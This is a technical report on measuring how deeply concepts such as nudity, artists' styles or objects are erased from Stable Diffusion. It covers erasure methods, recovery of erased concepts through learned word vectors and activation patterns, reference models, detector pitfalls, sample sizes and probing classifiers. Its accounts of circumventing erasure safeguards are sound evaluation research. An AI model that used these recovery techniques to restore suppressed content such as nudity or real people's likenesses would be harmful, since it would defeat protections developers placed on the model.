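# Measuring the depth of concept erasure in image generators through internal probes and relearning cost

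## What it means for an image generator to lose a concept

Concept erasure means editing a text-to-image model so that it stops drawing one chosen thing, such as an object, an artist's style, a person's face, or nudity. These models learn from billions of captioned web images, from which they pick up pornography, the styles of living painters and the likenesses of real people. Retraining on a cleaned collection is slow and expensive, and it may not remove the concept. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that retraining Stable Diffusion 2.0 this way took 150,000 GPU-hours. The new model still drew nudity, and over 4,703 test prompts a detector flagged 417 of its images, compared with 796 for version 1.4. A filter on finished images is easy to add, but anyone who has the code can delete it. Erasure instead makes a small change to the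 finished model, and the developer can then publish the changed weights.

The original model is the generator before such an edit, and the erased model is the generator after it. An erased model can stop drawing the concept for two different reasons. Under suppression, the model no longer produces the concept for ordinary prompts but keeps what it needs to produce it. Under removal, the model has lost what it needs and behaves like one that never learned the concept. The two cases are rarely distinguishable from images alone because of how the generator works.

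### The parts of a latent diffusion model

Most erasure research edits Stable Diffusion, an openly released latent diffusion model. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the design. An autoencoder compresses each image into a latent, a much smaller grid of numbers that keeps the visually important information. In Stable Diffusion v1.4, a 512 by 512 pixel image becomes a 64 by 64 grid with four values at each position. The diffusion model works entirely on these grids, and the autoencoder's decoder turns the finished latent into an image.

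The denoiser generates the image. In Stable Diffusion it is a U-Net, a network that narrows the grid and then widens it again. Developers train it by adding random noise to the latent of a real image and having it predict that noise. To make a new image, the sampler starts from pure noise and subtracts part of the noise the denoiser predicts at each of about 25 to 50 denoising steps.

The prompt enters through two other parts: a text encoder, which turns the words into a sequence of vectors, and cross-attention layers inside the denoiser, which bring those vectors to the image. Each position in the grid produces a query, and two weight matrices turn each prompt vector into a key and a value. The better a query matches a key, the more of the corresponding value flows into that position. Everything the prompt contributes has to pass through those key and value matrices. *MACE* (2024), a paper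 on erasing many concepts at once, calls cross-attention the pivotal interface between image and text.

The rest of the denoiser has no direct contact with the text, but it still holds a lot of information about what things look like. Gandikota and colleagues compared two similar car images made by Stable Diffusion, one from a prompt with the word "car" and one from a prompt without it. The cross-attention layers contributed to the car only when the prompt included the word, while the self-attention layers, in which positions of the image exchange information, contributed in both cases.

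One more mechanism matters for erasure. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, showed how to make a generator follow its prompt more closely without a separate image classifier. During training the caption is sometimes an empty string, as *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) explains, so a single network learns to denoise both with a prompt and without one. At each denoising step the sampler then runs the denoiser twice on the same noisy latent and combines the two predictions:

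$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon(z_t, t) + \alpha\,[\,\epsilon(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon(z_t, t)\,]$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy latent at step $t$, $c$ is the set of prompt vectors, $\epsilon$ is the predicted noise and $\alpha$ is the guidance scale. The bracketed term is the difference the prompt makes to the predicted noise. A scale of 1 gives the plain prompted prediction, and larger scales exaggerate the prompt's influence. *Beyond Prompt Attacks* (Zhu, 2026), an audit of erased Stable Diffusion models, uses 7.5.

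### Which weights each erasure method changes

Gandikota and colleagues built their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), directly on the guidance formula. They need no images of the concept, only its name. A frozen copy of the original model, with weights $\theta^*$, supplies the training signal, and the weights $\theta$ of a second copy change until its prompted prediction matches this target:

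$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t) - \eta\,[\,\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t)\,]$$

The right-hand side is guidance with a negative scale, and $\eta$ sets its strength. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) writes the same rule as a squared-error loss between the two sides. Suppose that at one spot in the latent the original model predicts 0.2 with an empty prompt and 0.5 with the prompt "Van Gogh", so the name adds 0.3. With $\eta = 1$ the target is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so the erased model learns to subtract 0.3 for the name instead. Guidance then magnifies the difference. At a scale of 7.5, the original model's guided prediction is 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.45. The erased model's is 0.2 − 7.5 × 0.3 = −2.05 if its empty-prompt prediction has stayed at 0.2.

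ESD has two variants. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention weights, and Gandikota and colleagues recommend it when the erasure should depend on the prompt, as with a named artist. ESD-u trains the rest of the denoiser and suits content such as nudity, which often appears in images whose prompts never mention it. In their tests, erasing Van Gogh's style with ESD-u also weakened other artists' styles somewhat, whereas ESD-x removed his style mainly when the prompt named him.

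Two other well-known methods also work chiefly on cross-attention. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023) derives Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which uses no training steps. UCE solves an equation for new key and value matrices that map the concept's text vectors to the outputs of a substitute, while keeping the outputs for a list of protected concepts as close as possible to the originals. According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), MACE trains a small adapter for each concept and fuses the adapters with a similar closed-form step, which lets it erase up to 100 concepts together.

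*Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2024) describes AdvUnlearn, which retrains the text encoder against adversarial prompts and leaves the denoiser unchanged. The paper reports that other diffusion models can use the retrained encoder as a plug-in. *Erased but Not Forgotten* (2025) describes Receler as inserting light adapters into the U-Net while leaving the text encoder unchanged. Both methods leave much of the original model intact, so anyone who restores the original text encoder or removes the adapters has the original model again.

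Some methods suppress a concept without changing the model's weights, so nothing is removed from the model. SAeUron edits the denoiser's activations (the values its layers compute as it runs). It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the activations down into a short list of features, and turns down the features that belong to the concept. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) adds a term to the guidance formula that steers each step away from unsafe content.

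The location of an edit does not determine how much the model loses. Zhu compared UCE with its successor RECE, which changes the same cross-attention matrices but repeats the closed-form edit on text vectors that still retrieve the concept. For three objects, restoring the concept required 1.8 to 3.7 times as much effort after RECE as after UCE, by a measure that Zhu computes on the frozen model.

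### Why clean samples do not settle the matter

Gandikota and colleagues wrote in 2023 that their method removes concepts permanently, so that it "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". Their evidence came from generated images, judged by user-study ratings for artists' styles and by detectors for nudity and objects. This evidence showed that the erased models no longer responded to the prompts as they had before, but it could not show that the removal was permanent.

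An erased diffusion model that draws no dog when prompted with "image of a dog" may still have everything it learned about dogs and be steering away from them. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) trace the mistaken belief that such a model has lost the concept to an analogy with meaningless prompts. A diffusion model given a string such as "asdf hjasfk" still draws a coherent picture, so an erased model that draws a coherent picture without a dog seems to treat "dog" as a meaningless string too.

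For example, an erased model that hits the ESD target exactly, with its empty-prompt prediction unchanged, still contains the whole difference that "Van Gogh" makes, with the sign reversed. A guidance scale of −7.5 therefore recovers the prediction of 2.45. Real fine-tuning only approximates the target, so reversing the guidance may not work cleanly on an actual checkpoint. But a model could satisfy the training objective perfectly without losing anything.

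Whether samples come out clean also depends on the prompts. When Zhu ran SLD on explicit prompts, a nudity detector flagged 85.5% of 1,500 images. On 931 prompts from a standard benchmark, most of them suggestive rather than explicit, the rate was 14.1%. The benchmark alone would have made the method look fairly effective. A finite sample can also miss rare failures. In another of Zhu's tests, a repaired UCE model produced no flagged images in 1,500, but the exact 95% confidence interval for its true rate still extended to 0.25%, or 2,500 images per million.

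Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) gave the first broad demonstration that erased models retain concepts they no longer show, in the same year that ESD appeared. In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, they tested seven methods, including ESD, UCE and SLD, without changing the erased models' weights. They used Textual Inversion, which adds a new word and adjusts only that word's vector until the erased model, prompted with the word, can denoise a few example images of the concept. They then prompted the model with the new word in place of the concept's name.

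Prompting with a learned vector brought back most of the erased concepts that Pham and colleagues tested. For ten kinds of object, an image classifier recognised the concept in 77.9% of the original model's images. Averaged over the seven erasure methods, it recognised the concept in 9.9% of the erased models' images without the vector and 57.9% with it. For ESD, the vector raised the figure from 0.2% to 60.1%. Recognition of two celebrities' faces rose from 8.2% to 67.1%. Pham and colleagues concluded that the methods perform a kind of input filtering, in which the concept stays in the model but its usual name no longer produces it. They also found that vectors learned on erased models produced the concept in the original model, which is consistent with erasure having changed only which inputs produce the concept.

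The example images might teach the model the concept afresh through the learned vector, instead of recovering what the model kept after erasure. Pham and colleagues tested this in two ways. They compared Textual Inversion's results on concepts well represented in Stable Diffusion's training data with its results on concepts probably absent from it, and they trained two small diffusion models on handwritten digits, one of them without one digit class. In both experiments, the learned vectors did significantly worse on what the model had never seen. This largely rules out that explanation, but the images may still have helped, and the nudity results suggest that they did. The average count of exposed body parts rose from 26.2 in the erased models to 170.9 with the learned vector, compared with 99.75 in the original model. The count presumably exceeded the original's because they put the vector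 in front of every prompt, including prompts for which the original model would have drawn clothed people.

The object results do not fully support the claim that all seven methods "can be fully circumvented". Against Forget-Me-Not, which trains the denoiser to stop attending to the concept's words, the learned vectors recovered parachutes at 93.4% but churches and English springers at 0.0%. Those zeros could reflect a failed search rather than removal of the concepts. Plain Textual Inversion also failed against SLD and negative prompting, two similar methods applied at sampling time, until Pham and colleagues redesigned the search for each. Both methods leave the model's weights unchanged, so the concept was certainly still there when the search missed it.

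### Avoidance, destruction and the model that never learned

Lu and colleagues proposed a now common distinction between two ways an edit can work inside the model. Guidance-based avoidance redirects the model so that the prompt no longer leads to the concept, but images of the concept remain about as likely as before under the model's own distribution. Destruction-based removal is described on the project page for the NeurIPS 2025 version as reducing the unconditional likelihood of the concept while keeping guidance intact. The prompt "dog" still steers the model towards dogs, but images of dogs are now unlikely, so the model generates something similar instead.

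The two terms of the guidance formula correspond only roughly to this division, since the same weights compute both. Avoidance changes the bracketed term, which is the difference the prompt makes, and destruction changes the prediction to which that term is added. This correspondence explains two of the patterns that Lu and colleagues expected and largely found. Methods that lean towards destruction tend to draw the same substitute repeatedly, because the pull towards the concept is intact and ends at the concept's nearest neighbour, while methods that lean towards avoidance draw more varied substitutes. Destruction also tends to do more damage to unrelated concepts.

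Lu and colleagues tested seven methods on ten objects and three styles, using inputs that ranged from learned word vectors to half-finished images of the concept. Their results suggest that most existing methods, including UCE, ESD-x and ESD-u, rely on avoidance. Some methods did not fit clearly into either category, and Lu and colleagues say that the dichotomy "is not absolute". Task Vector, for example, trains a copy of the model towards the concept and then shifts the weights in the opposite direction. It held up well against learned word vectors but could still fill in the missing part of a Van Gogh.

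Machine unlearning, an older field that grew out of privacy concerns, aims for a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. Gandikota and colleagues distinguished their goal from this one, since nobody can list the images from which a model learned nudity or an artist's style. The survey *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025) makes the same distinction and describes erasure as suppressing concepts, without trying to simulate "never learned" behaviour. Part of the field, then, does not promise removal. Suppression may be enough for a developer whose users reach the model only through an online service, but it offers weaker protection once the weights are public.

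The best available standard for removal is nonetheless a model that never learned the concept. Destruction is a stricter standard. Lu and colleagues say that an ideally destroyed concept should not appear under any circumstances, but even a model that never saw the concept would fail that test, because anyone can teach it the concept with enough pictures. Destruction can also damage related abilities. A model that had never seen a golf ball would still draw white spheres and dimpled surfaces, whereas an edit that sharply lowers the likelihood of golf balls may impair the model's ability to draw them. An erased model should therefore be compared with a never-trained reference, a comparable model whose training data did not contain the concept, to see whether it is as far from the concept as the reference is.

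### Depth as the amount of outside help

Pham and colleagues barred their hypothetical attacker from changing the erased model's weights, because fine-tuning on enough example images would bring any concept back and so prove nothing. Erasure should therefore be measured by how much outside help the concept needs to return, which this report calls the depth of the erasure. That help can be information, computation or weight change. Information is whatever the tester supplies about the concept, such as example photographs or activations copied from the original model. Computation is the search, such as the optimisation steps used to learn a word vector. Weight change is further training of the erased model.

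Information is the hardest of these to account for. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) bring concepts back by adding activation patterns from the original model to the erased one. They note that their positive results might mean the edit had only weakened or bypassed a concept that was still there, but that the model might also have synthesized the concept from the supplied pattern. The more information is supplied to bring a concept back, the less its return shows about the erased model.

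Zhu goes furthest in reducing depth to a single number. The audit keeps the weights and prompt fixed and adds a small correction to the denoiser's prediction at every step. An optimiser looks for the smallest total correction that makes two independent classifiers both recognise the concept in the final image. In the ideal case, this minimum equals the negative logarithm of the probability that the model draws the concept unaided. The practical version is not exactly equal to this quantity, and Zhu claims only that it ranks models correctly. In a simpler version with one classifier, the original model scores near 0 by design. Across 31 erased models, the average scores are 4.2 for SLD, 145.9 for UCE and 257.6 for ESD.

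These figures form a scale with no natural point at which suppression ends and removal begins. Low values are stronger evidence than high ones. A low value proves that the concept can be recovered easily, but a high value shows only that the optimiser found no easier way to recover it. High values also fall when the optimiser gets more time. In a small set of cases, the relearning cost fell by about 40% when Zhu raised the budget from 60 to 150, although the ranking of methods stayed the same.

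A scale of this kind also covers only one sort of help. In Zhu's comparison of three methods, the ESD checkpoints, which are ESD-x models, show the deepest erasure. Zhu interprets this as fine-tuning having removed the concept from the denoiser's predictions. Lu and colleagues class ESD-x among the avoiders, partly because learned word vectors easily bring its concepts back. Some of the disagreement may arise because the two papers tested partly different concepts, but both findings can be true of the same model. Zhu reports erased models that are hard to push back to the concept through the denoising steps but still produce it under a text attack, and recommends interpreting the two kinds of test together. Because the depth of an erasure can vary with the kind of help, a depth figure means little unless it is reported with the help the test supplied.

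## Setting the reference points before measuring

Suppose a tester gives outside help to a model from which the concept of cats has been erased, and finds a cat in 15% of its images. The figure means little until the tester knows how often the original model draws a cat for the same prompts, how often the erased model draws one without help, and how often the detector finds a cat in pictures of other animals. It also matters how a model that never learned about cats would respond to the same help, which is much harder to find out.

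### Checking that the erasure happened

Shi and colleagues put these checks at the start of SAE-Audit, their procedure for testing erased models by changing activations. They work with matched pairs of prompts. One prompt names the concept, such as "a photo of a cat on a busy city sidewalk", and the other keeps the scene but replaces the cat with a dog. A candidate unit is one such pair plus a random seed, which fixes the starting noise. The detector gives each image a score $F$ between 0 and 1, and a unit is eligible only if all of these hold:

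$$F(\text{original, cat}) \ge \tau^{+}, \qquad F(\text{original, dog}) \le \tau^{-}, \qquad F(\text{erased, cat}) \le \tau^{E}$$

If the original model draws no cat, we cannot use the unit to tell whether the edit did anything. If the detector finds a cat in the dog picture, a later positive may only be a response to the street or to any furry animal. If the erased model still draws the cat, we cannot use the unit to test whether the concept can be brought back.

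Shi and colleagues set the thresholds on scenes reserved for this purpose. By default, $\tau^{+}$ is the lowest score at which at least 95% of the accepted images come from prompts that name the concept. The threshold $\tau^{-}$ is the score that 90% of the neutral images stay below, and $\tau^{E}$ is halfway between the two. About a tenth of the neutral images will therefore fail however good the detector is, so the average failure rate of 9% for neutral prompts does not measure the detector's quality.

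For cats erased with UCE, the screening started with 200 candidate units. It excluded 13 because the original model drew no convincing cat, 16 because the dog picture scored too high, and 5 because the erased model still drew a cat, which left 166. A method-concept pairing went forward if it had at least 80 eligible units, with at least 16 in each of two later sets of scenes, for validation and the final test. Of 78 pairings (six methods and thirteen concepts), 67 passed. The other 11 fell short mainly because the edit had not suppressed the concept. Seven of them used SPEED, which edits only the value matrices in cross-attention. Its Van Gogh model still drew the style in 154 of 200 units.

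Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026), in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, had the same problem when they erased golf balls with UCE. Before any testing, a classifier still recognised a golf ball in 80% of the model's images. They suspect the hyperparameters or the format of the text embeddings caused this. UCE worked well on cats for Shi and colleagues, so the failure is specific to this checkpoint and is weak evidence about the method in general. Aladawi and colleagues class such a model as "Failed", separately from "Vulnerable" models, whose erasure later fine-tuning undoes, and "Robust" models, whose erasure survives it.

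Failed erasure needs to be its own outcome because hiding it distorts the comparison between methods. If the golf-ball model stays in a relearning test, it counts as having recovered the concept from zero images, which looks like extremely shallow erasure. If a tester drops it, the method's average improves because only successes remain. SPEED's recovery figures in SAE-Audit, for instance, cover only the six concepts it suppressed. A similar gap exists within the pairings that pass. For nudity under ESD-x, the erased model failed outright on 43 of the 133 otherwise sound units, and the recovery rate describes only the other 90, so readers need both the failure count and the recovery rate.

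The count of failures depends on $\tau^{E}$, which can be very strict. In development runs on cats it was about 0.003, because the cat detector spreads its probability over a thousand classes and gives almost everything a score near zero. An image can therefore count as a failed erasure at a score far below the 0.25 that Shi and colleagues require to count a cat as recovered. This strictness keeps doubtful images out of the recovery test, but it probably makes the cat edits look worse than a viewer would judge them.

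### The ceiling and the floor

The ceiling is the original model's score on the same prompts with the same detector. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports it alongside the erasure results. The classifier's top five guesses included the requested object for 97.6% of the original Stable Diffusion model's images. Ceilings for styles can be much lower. On the test scenes of Shi and colleagues, the detector accepted only 47% of the original model's Monet images, so a recovery rate of 40% would be nearly complete for Monet but far from complete for a bicycle, where the original model scored 100%.

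Zero is often too low a floor, because a test can raise the score without supplying any information about the concept. When Shi and colleagues added a random activation pattern to a model from which SDErasure had erased bicycles, the detector found bicycles in 44% of the images. The model's images had scored 0.40 on average before that, and the random pattern pushed many of them over the cutoff of 0.6. Every test therefore needs a control that applies the same amount of change without supplying information about the concept.

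A random control shows what the disturbance does to the erased model. It does not show what the same help would do for a model with nothing to recover, and for that the tester needs a never-trained reference. With a ceiling and a floor in hand, a recovery rate $r$ becomes a position between them:

$$s = \frac{r - r_{\text{floor}}}{r_{\text{ceiling}} - r_{\text{floor}}}$$

Suppose the erased model produces 7 positives in 48 images on the test and the original model produces 21. With a floor of zero, the erased model's recovery is 7/21, or 33%. If a reference model never trained on the concept produced 3 positives with the same help, the floor would rise to 3 and the recovery would drop to 4/18, or 22%.

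### Substitutes for a model that never learned

Retraining the original model from scratch on the same data without the concept would give an exact reference, but doing this for every concept is too expensive. Testers can use three substitutes instead.

Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers filtered its training images, is the closest thing to a ready-made reference for nudity, and using it takes almost no work. But it has a different text encoder from version 1.4, so a difference between it and an erased copy of 1.4 could have several causes. It also still generates nudity. Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues (2026), in *eval-unlearn*, a software library for comparing erasure methods, attribute the frequent failure of retraining on curated data to compositionality, a model's ability to combine things it has learned into something it has not seen. If compositionality explains the nudity in Stable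 Diffusion 2.0, the model is a fair floor, since any model never trained on nudity would have the same ability. If the filter simply missed many images, the floor is too high. Testers cannot distinguish between these explanations from the generated images alone. And no filtered model exists for most concepts that researchers erase, such as golf balls.

Retraining a small model without the concept solves the filtering problem. Pham and colleagues did this with handwritten digits, where leaving out one class is easy to do and verify. Training takes little computing power, so the tester can repeat it with several seeds. But a digit model lacks the scale of a large generator. It has no web captions and few neighbouring concepts from which to assemble the missing one, so the floor it gives may be lower than a large generator's.

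Testers can avoid retraining altogether by inventing a concept. They fine-tune the original model on pictures of it, then erase it, and use the model from before the fine-tuning as the never-trained reference. TOFU, a language-model benchmark built on fictitious authors, uses the same principle. This approach requires one fine-tuning run, but the model learns the invented concept late and from a small set of examples, whereas it learns a real one from many captions and alongside everything else. The invented concept may therefore be easier to erase, and a method that removes it completely may only suppress a real one.

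### What comparison with a reference has shown

Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, made the comparison for both language and image models. The "reference" in their title is a fixed answer or a classifier, and they argue that a model can pass a test based on one while keeping the unwanted knowledge. On TOFU, they scored one language model with the benchmark's measure of forgetting, on which 0 is best. The model scored −5.03 against paraphrased answers and −31.05 against the original answers, and it still repeated the invented facts word for word.

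Their alternative, called FADE, compares an erased model with a never-trained one over whatever the two models produce:

$$\text{FADE} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\log \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)}{p_{\text{er}}(x \mid c)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{er}}}\!\left[\log \frac{p_{\text{er}}(x \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)}\right]$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ and $p_{\text{er}}$ are the probabilities that the reference model and the erased model assign to an image $x$ for prompt $c$. The tester samples images from both models and checks how much less probable each model's images are under the other model. Identical models score 0. Calculating exact image probabilities for a diffusion model takes too much computation, so Cho and colleagues instead use the difference between the two models' denoising errors, summed over 100 noise levels.

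For the image experiments, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on UnlearnCanvas, a set of images in 50 artistic styles, and trained the references on the same set without Monet, Picasso and Van Gogh. They then erased each of the three styles with ESD and three other methods, EDiff, SalUn and SHS. The results for Van Gogh were:

| Model | Images not classified as Van Gogh | FADE from the reference |
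|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 108.2 |
| Reference with another seed | 99% | 1.92 |
| ESD | 100% | 209.4 |
| EDiff | 98% | 327.8 |
| SalUn | 26% | 216.9 |
| SHS | 88% | 149.2 |

The classifier cannot distinguish ESD from a never-trained model, but FADE places ESD about a hundred times as far from the reference as a second reference is. The two measures differ because the never-trained models, when asked for a Van Gogh, all drew the same wrong style, with browns and blues and a wavy background, whereas ESD and EDiff drew pictures with hardly any style. Cho and colleagues point out that this blankness reveals the edit, because anyone can see that the model avoids one particular name.

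Because the seeds agree closely, testers may not need many reference models to get a stable floor. FADE is harder to use as a measure of depth, since a high score can come from a strange substitute for the style or from general damage to image quality as easily as from leftover knowledge. In the table, the original model, which draws Van Gogh on request, is closer to the reference than any of the erased models. So FADE can show that an erased model behaves differently from one that never learned the style, but not how much of the style is left in it.

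The image reference models are also imperfect substitutes for models never trained on the style. Like the original model, they appear to start from Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose web training data presumably included many images of Van Gogh's work. So although the references were not trained on the UnlearnCanvas version of the style, they may well have learned the painter's work earlier.

### What the detector accepts

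The detector's mistakes also affect the recovery rate. Shi and colleagues count a concept as recovered only when the detector's score exceeds a strict cutoff, which they set for each concept before looking at its test images. Where no conventional value existed, they chose the cutoff using pilot images from the neutral prompts. They set the bicycle cutoff at 0.6 because motorcycles scored up to 0.41 on the bicycle detector, and the truck cutoff at 0.7 because cars scored up to 0.52 as trucks.

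Shi and colleagues were less strict with the eligibility thresholds. The original rule left too few eligible units for the painter Ernst Ludwig Kirchner, and they changed it after seeing how many validation and test units were available. Kirchner accounts for five of the 67 pairings. They disclose the change and call the whole set of results exploratory.

Scenes need the same care as thresholds, since a test tuned on street scenes might succeed by reproducing streets. SAE-Audit has five families of scenes for each concept, such as streets or close-ups. It uses three to build the test, one to choose its strength and one for the final measurement. All five share the same seeds, so the final measurement uses new scenes but not new starting noise. Test scenes also become less informative with reuse, and Shi and colleagues reused theirs for a second round of audits. When they later tried the cat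 test on new scenes, the detector found cats in 7 of 48 images, compared with 29 of 38 in the earlier round. The new scenes may not explain the whole drop, because the team had also rebuilt the model from public weights and kept every unit instead of filtering for eligible ones.

Even with a well-chosen cutoff, a detector can mistake texture or fragments for the concept. Some of the recovered "bicycles" were frame patterns that filled the picture. The prompts asked for a person with the bicycle, but a person detector found one in only 1% of these images, compared with at least 99% of the original model's. For Van Gogh, a detector that had to choose among five styles gave nearly uniform orange fields scores of up to 0.93, apparently because no other style fitted better. They were excluded only because the cutoff was unusually high, at 0.951.

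An easy way to look for this problem is to give the detector a competing label. Shi and colleagues added "a pointillist painting" to the 45 labels of the detector they had used for Georges Seurat, and found that most of the apparent recovery of his style in a model erased with ESD-x was just dots. The share of that model's images counted as Seurat fell from 94% to 19%, while the share for the original model fell only from 88% to 75%.

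Detectors also miss real examples. On the new cat scenes, the detector accepted only 21 of the original model's 48 images, but a majority of three human raters recognised a cat in 18 of 20 images from the original model. The samples may not be the same, but the gap suggests that a cutoff of 0.25 rejects many images that people would recognise as cats. A small set of human ratings for the original model and the control is therefore a useful check on the ceiling and the floor.

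### How many images a comparison needs

The new cat test gave 7 positives in 48 images with the concept's activation pattern added and 0 in 48 with a random pattern of the same size. An exact 95% confidence interval contains every true rate for which the observed count is not among the most extreme 2.5% of results on either side. For 0 of 48, the upper limit solves $(1-p)^{48} = 0.025$, which gives 7.4%. For 7 of 48, or 14.6%, the interval runs from 6.1% to 27.8%.

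The slight overlap between the intervals does not settle whether the rates differ. Both conditions used the same prompts and seeds, so the images can be compared in pairs. Seven pairs had a positive from the concept pattern alone, and none had a positive from the random pattern alone. If the two patterns were equally effective, each of the seven pairs would be equally likely to favor either pattern, and the chance of all seven favoring the same one would be $2 \times (1/2)^7$, about 1.6%. The difference is probably real, but at 14.6 percentage points it is below the 20 that Shi and colleagues had earlier required before calling a concept recovered.

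To plan a new comparison, a tester can choose the two rates to separate, $p_1$ and $p_2$, and compute the number of images needed per condition:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

An 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 10% and 30%, at the usual 5% significance level, requires 59 images per condition. Separating 5% from 15% takes 138, and 5% from 10% takes 432. These numbers come from an approximate formula that becomes unreliable when either rate is close to zero.

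The required sample size of 138 also assumes independent images, but the 48 cat images came from only six scene families, about eight from each. Images of the same scene tend to succeed or fail together. If $m$ is the number of images per scene and $\rho$ is the correlation between them, the required sample grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With eight images per scene and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.1, so the 48 images carry about as much information as 15 independent ones, and the required sample rises from 138 to about 430. For the same total number of images, using more scenes with fewer seeds each gives a more precise estimate.

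Even when no image tests positive, a tester needs 368 independent images to put the upper limit of the interval below 1%. The smallest test set that SAE-Audit allows has 16 units, and 0 positives out of 16 is still compatible with a true rate as high as 20.6%.

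## Reading the concept from activations with probing classifiers

A probe is a small classifier that predicts whether a concept is present from a model's activations, whereas a detector judges the finished image. If a probe can still distinguish cats from dogs using the activations of a model that no longer draws cats, either information about cats survived the edit or it reached the activations some other way, such as through the prompt. Most of the work in designing a probe goes into telling these two cases apart.

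Researchers who study concept erasure also use "probe" more loosely. Lu and colleagues call all of their tests probes, including those that use learned word vectors or half-finished images, although none of them trains a classifier on activations.

### From matched prompts to a score

The tester starts with matched pairs of prompts like those in SAE-Audit. The model generates an image for each prompt from the same starting noise, and the tester records the activations of chosen layers at chosen denoising steps. Each recording is a grid with one vector per position. Averaging over the positions leaves a single vector for each image, layer and step:

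$$a = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{u=1}^{P} h_{\ell,t}(u)$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}(u)$ is the activation of layer $\ell$ at step $t$ and position $u$, and $P$ is the number of positions. Averaging over positions keeps the probe small, but it weakens the signal from a concept that occupies only a small part of the image.

The label $y$ is 1 if the prompt named the concept and 0 if it did not. A linear probe has one weight per value in $a$, collected in $w$, and an offset $b$. Training minimises

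$$\mathcal{L}(w,b) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[y_i\log\sigma(w^\top a_i+b)+(1-y_i)\log\big(1-\sigma(w^\top a_i+b)\big)\Big]+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

where $\sigma$ converts the sum into a probability, $n$ is the number of training images and $\lambda$ penalises large weights. The generator's own weights stay fixed. The tester then measures accuracy on scenes that the probe did not see in training.

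The probe needs to be tested on held-out scenes because a linear probe with more input values than training images can almost always separate the training set perfectly, whatever the labels are. The middle layers of Stable Diffusion's denoiser have 1,280 values at each position, while a training set the size of SAE-Audit's, with at most 80 eligible units per concept, would supply at most 160 images.

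Probing results from unedited models can guide the choice of which layers and denoising steps to probe. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, trained a separate linear probe on each of the 16 self-attention layers of Stable Diffusion v1.4 at each of 15 denoising steps. The probes predicted which pixels belonged to the main object and how far away each part of the scene was. Chen and colleagues generated the images and labelled them with existing vision models, using 246 images for training and 371 for testing. At the last step, the object probes on the decoder half of the network averaged 0.85, where 1 means that the predicted and labelled object areas coincide. Most of the improvement came in the first five steps, when the picture still looked like noise to a person. Probes on a copy of the model with random weights reached at most 0.30.

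Convolutional layers generally gave weaker results in the same work. An audit should therefore include several early steps and the self-attention layers, which ESD-x and UCE leave unedited.

For named concepts, Shi and colleagues ranked 38 blocks of the denoiser by how much the original model's average activation changed when the concept entered the prompt. One rule divided this change by its variability across prompts and seeds, and the other divided it by the usual size of the activations. The two rules never selected the same three blocks. It is safest to choose layers using only the original model, before running the erased one, because searching dozens of layers and steps of the erased model for the highest accuracy will usually turn up a high one by chance.

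The score has the same form as the recovery score in the previous section, with probe accuracy in place of the recovery rate:

$$s = \frac{A_{\text{erased}} - A_{\text{reference}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{reference}}}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that probes reach an accuracy of 0.95 on the original model, 0.93 on the erased model and 0.90 on a reference model never trained on the concept. The score is (0.93 − 0.90)/(0.95 − 0.90) = 0.6, so the erased model keeps 60% of the accuracy that training on the concept added. Without the reference, the drop from 0.95 to 0.93 would look as if the edit had removed almost nothing.

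In this example, the score is also very sensitive to sampling error. If the 0.93 comes from 200 test images, its 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.89 to 0.96, so the score could be anywhere from −0.2 to 1.2 even if the other two accuracies were known exactly. By the sample-size formula in the previous section, distinguishing 0.93 from 0.90 takes about 1,350 independent images per model. Harder test scenes, or a contrast with a close relative such as a lynx, can widen the gap between the original model and the reference, which makes a small test more useful.

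The tester also has to decide which model to train the probe on. Training a new probe on each model shows whether any linear pattern separates the two kinds of image. Training a probe on the original model and applying it unchanged to the erased one shows whether the same pattern still separates them. If the transferred probe fails and the new one succeeds, the edit has moved the information without destroying it, so the failure of a transferred probe is weak evidence of removal.

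### The text encoder

Probing the text encoder is easy, but for most erasure methods the result is known in advance. Shi and colleagues audited checkpoints from six methods, all of which differ from Stable Diffusion v1.4 only in the denoiser's weights. A probe on the text encoder would therefore have the same accuracy on the original and erased models, and the score would be exactly 1 however thoroughly the edit had changed the denoiser.

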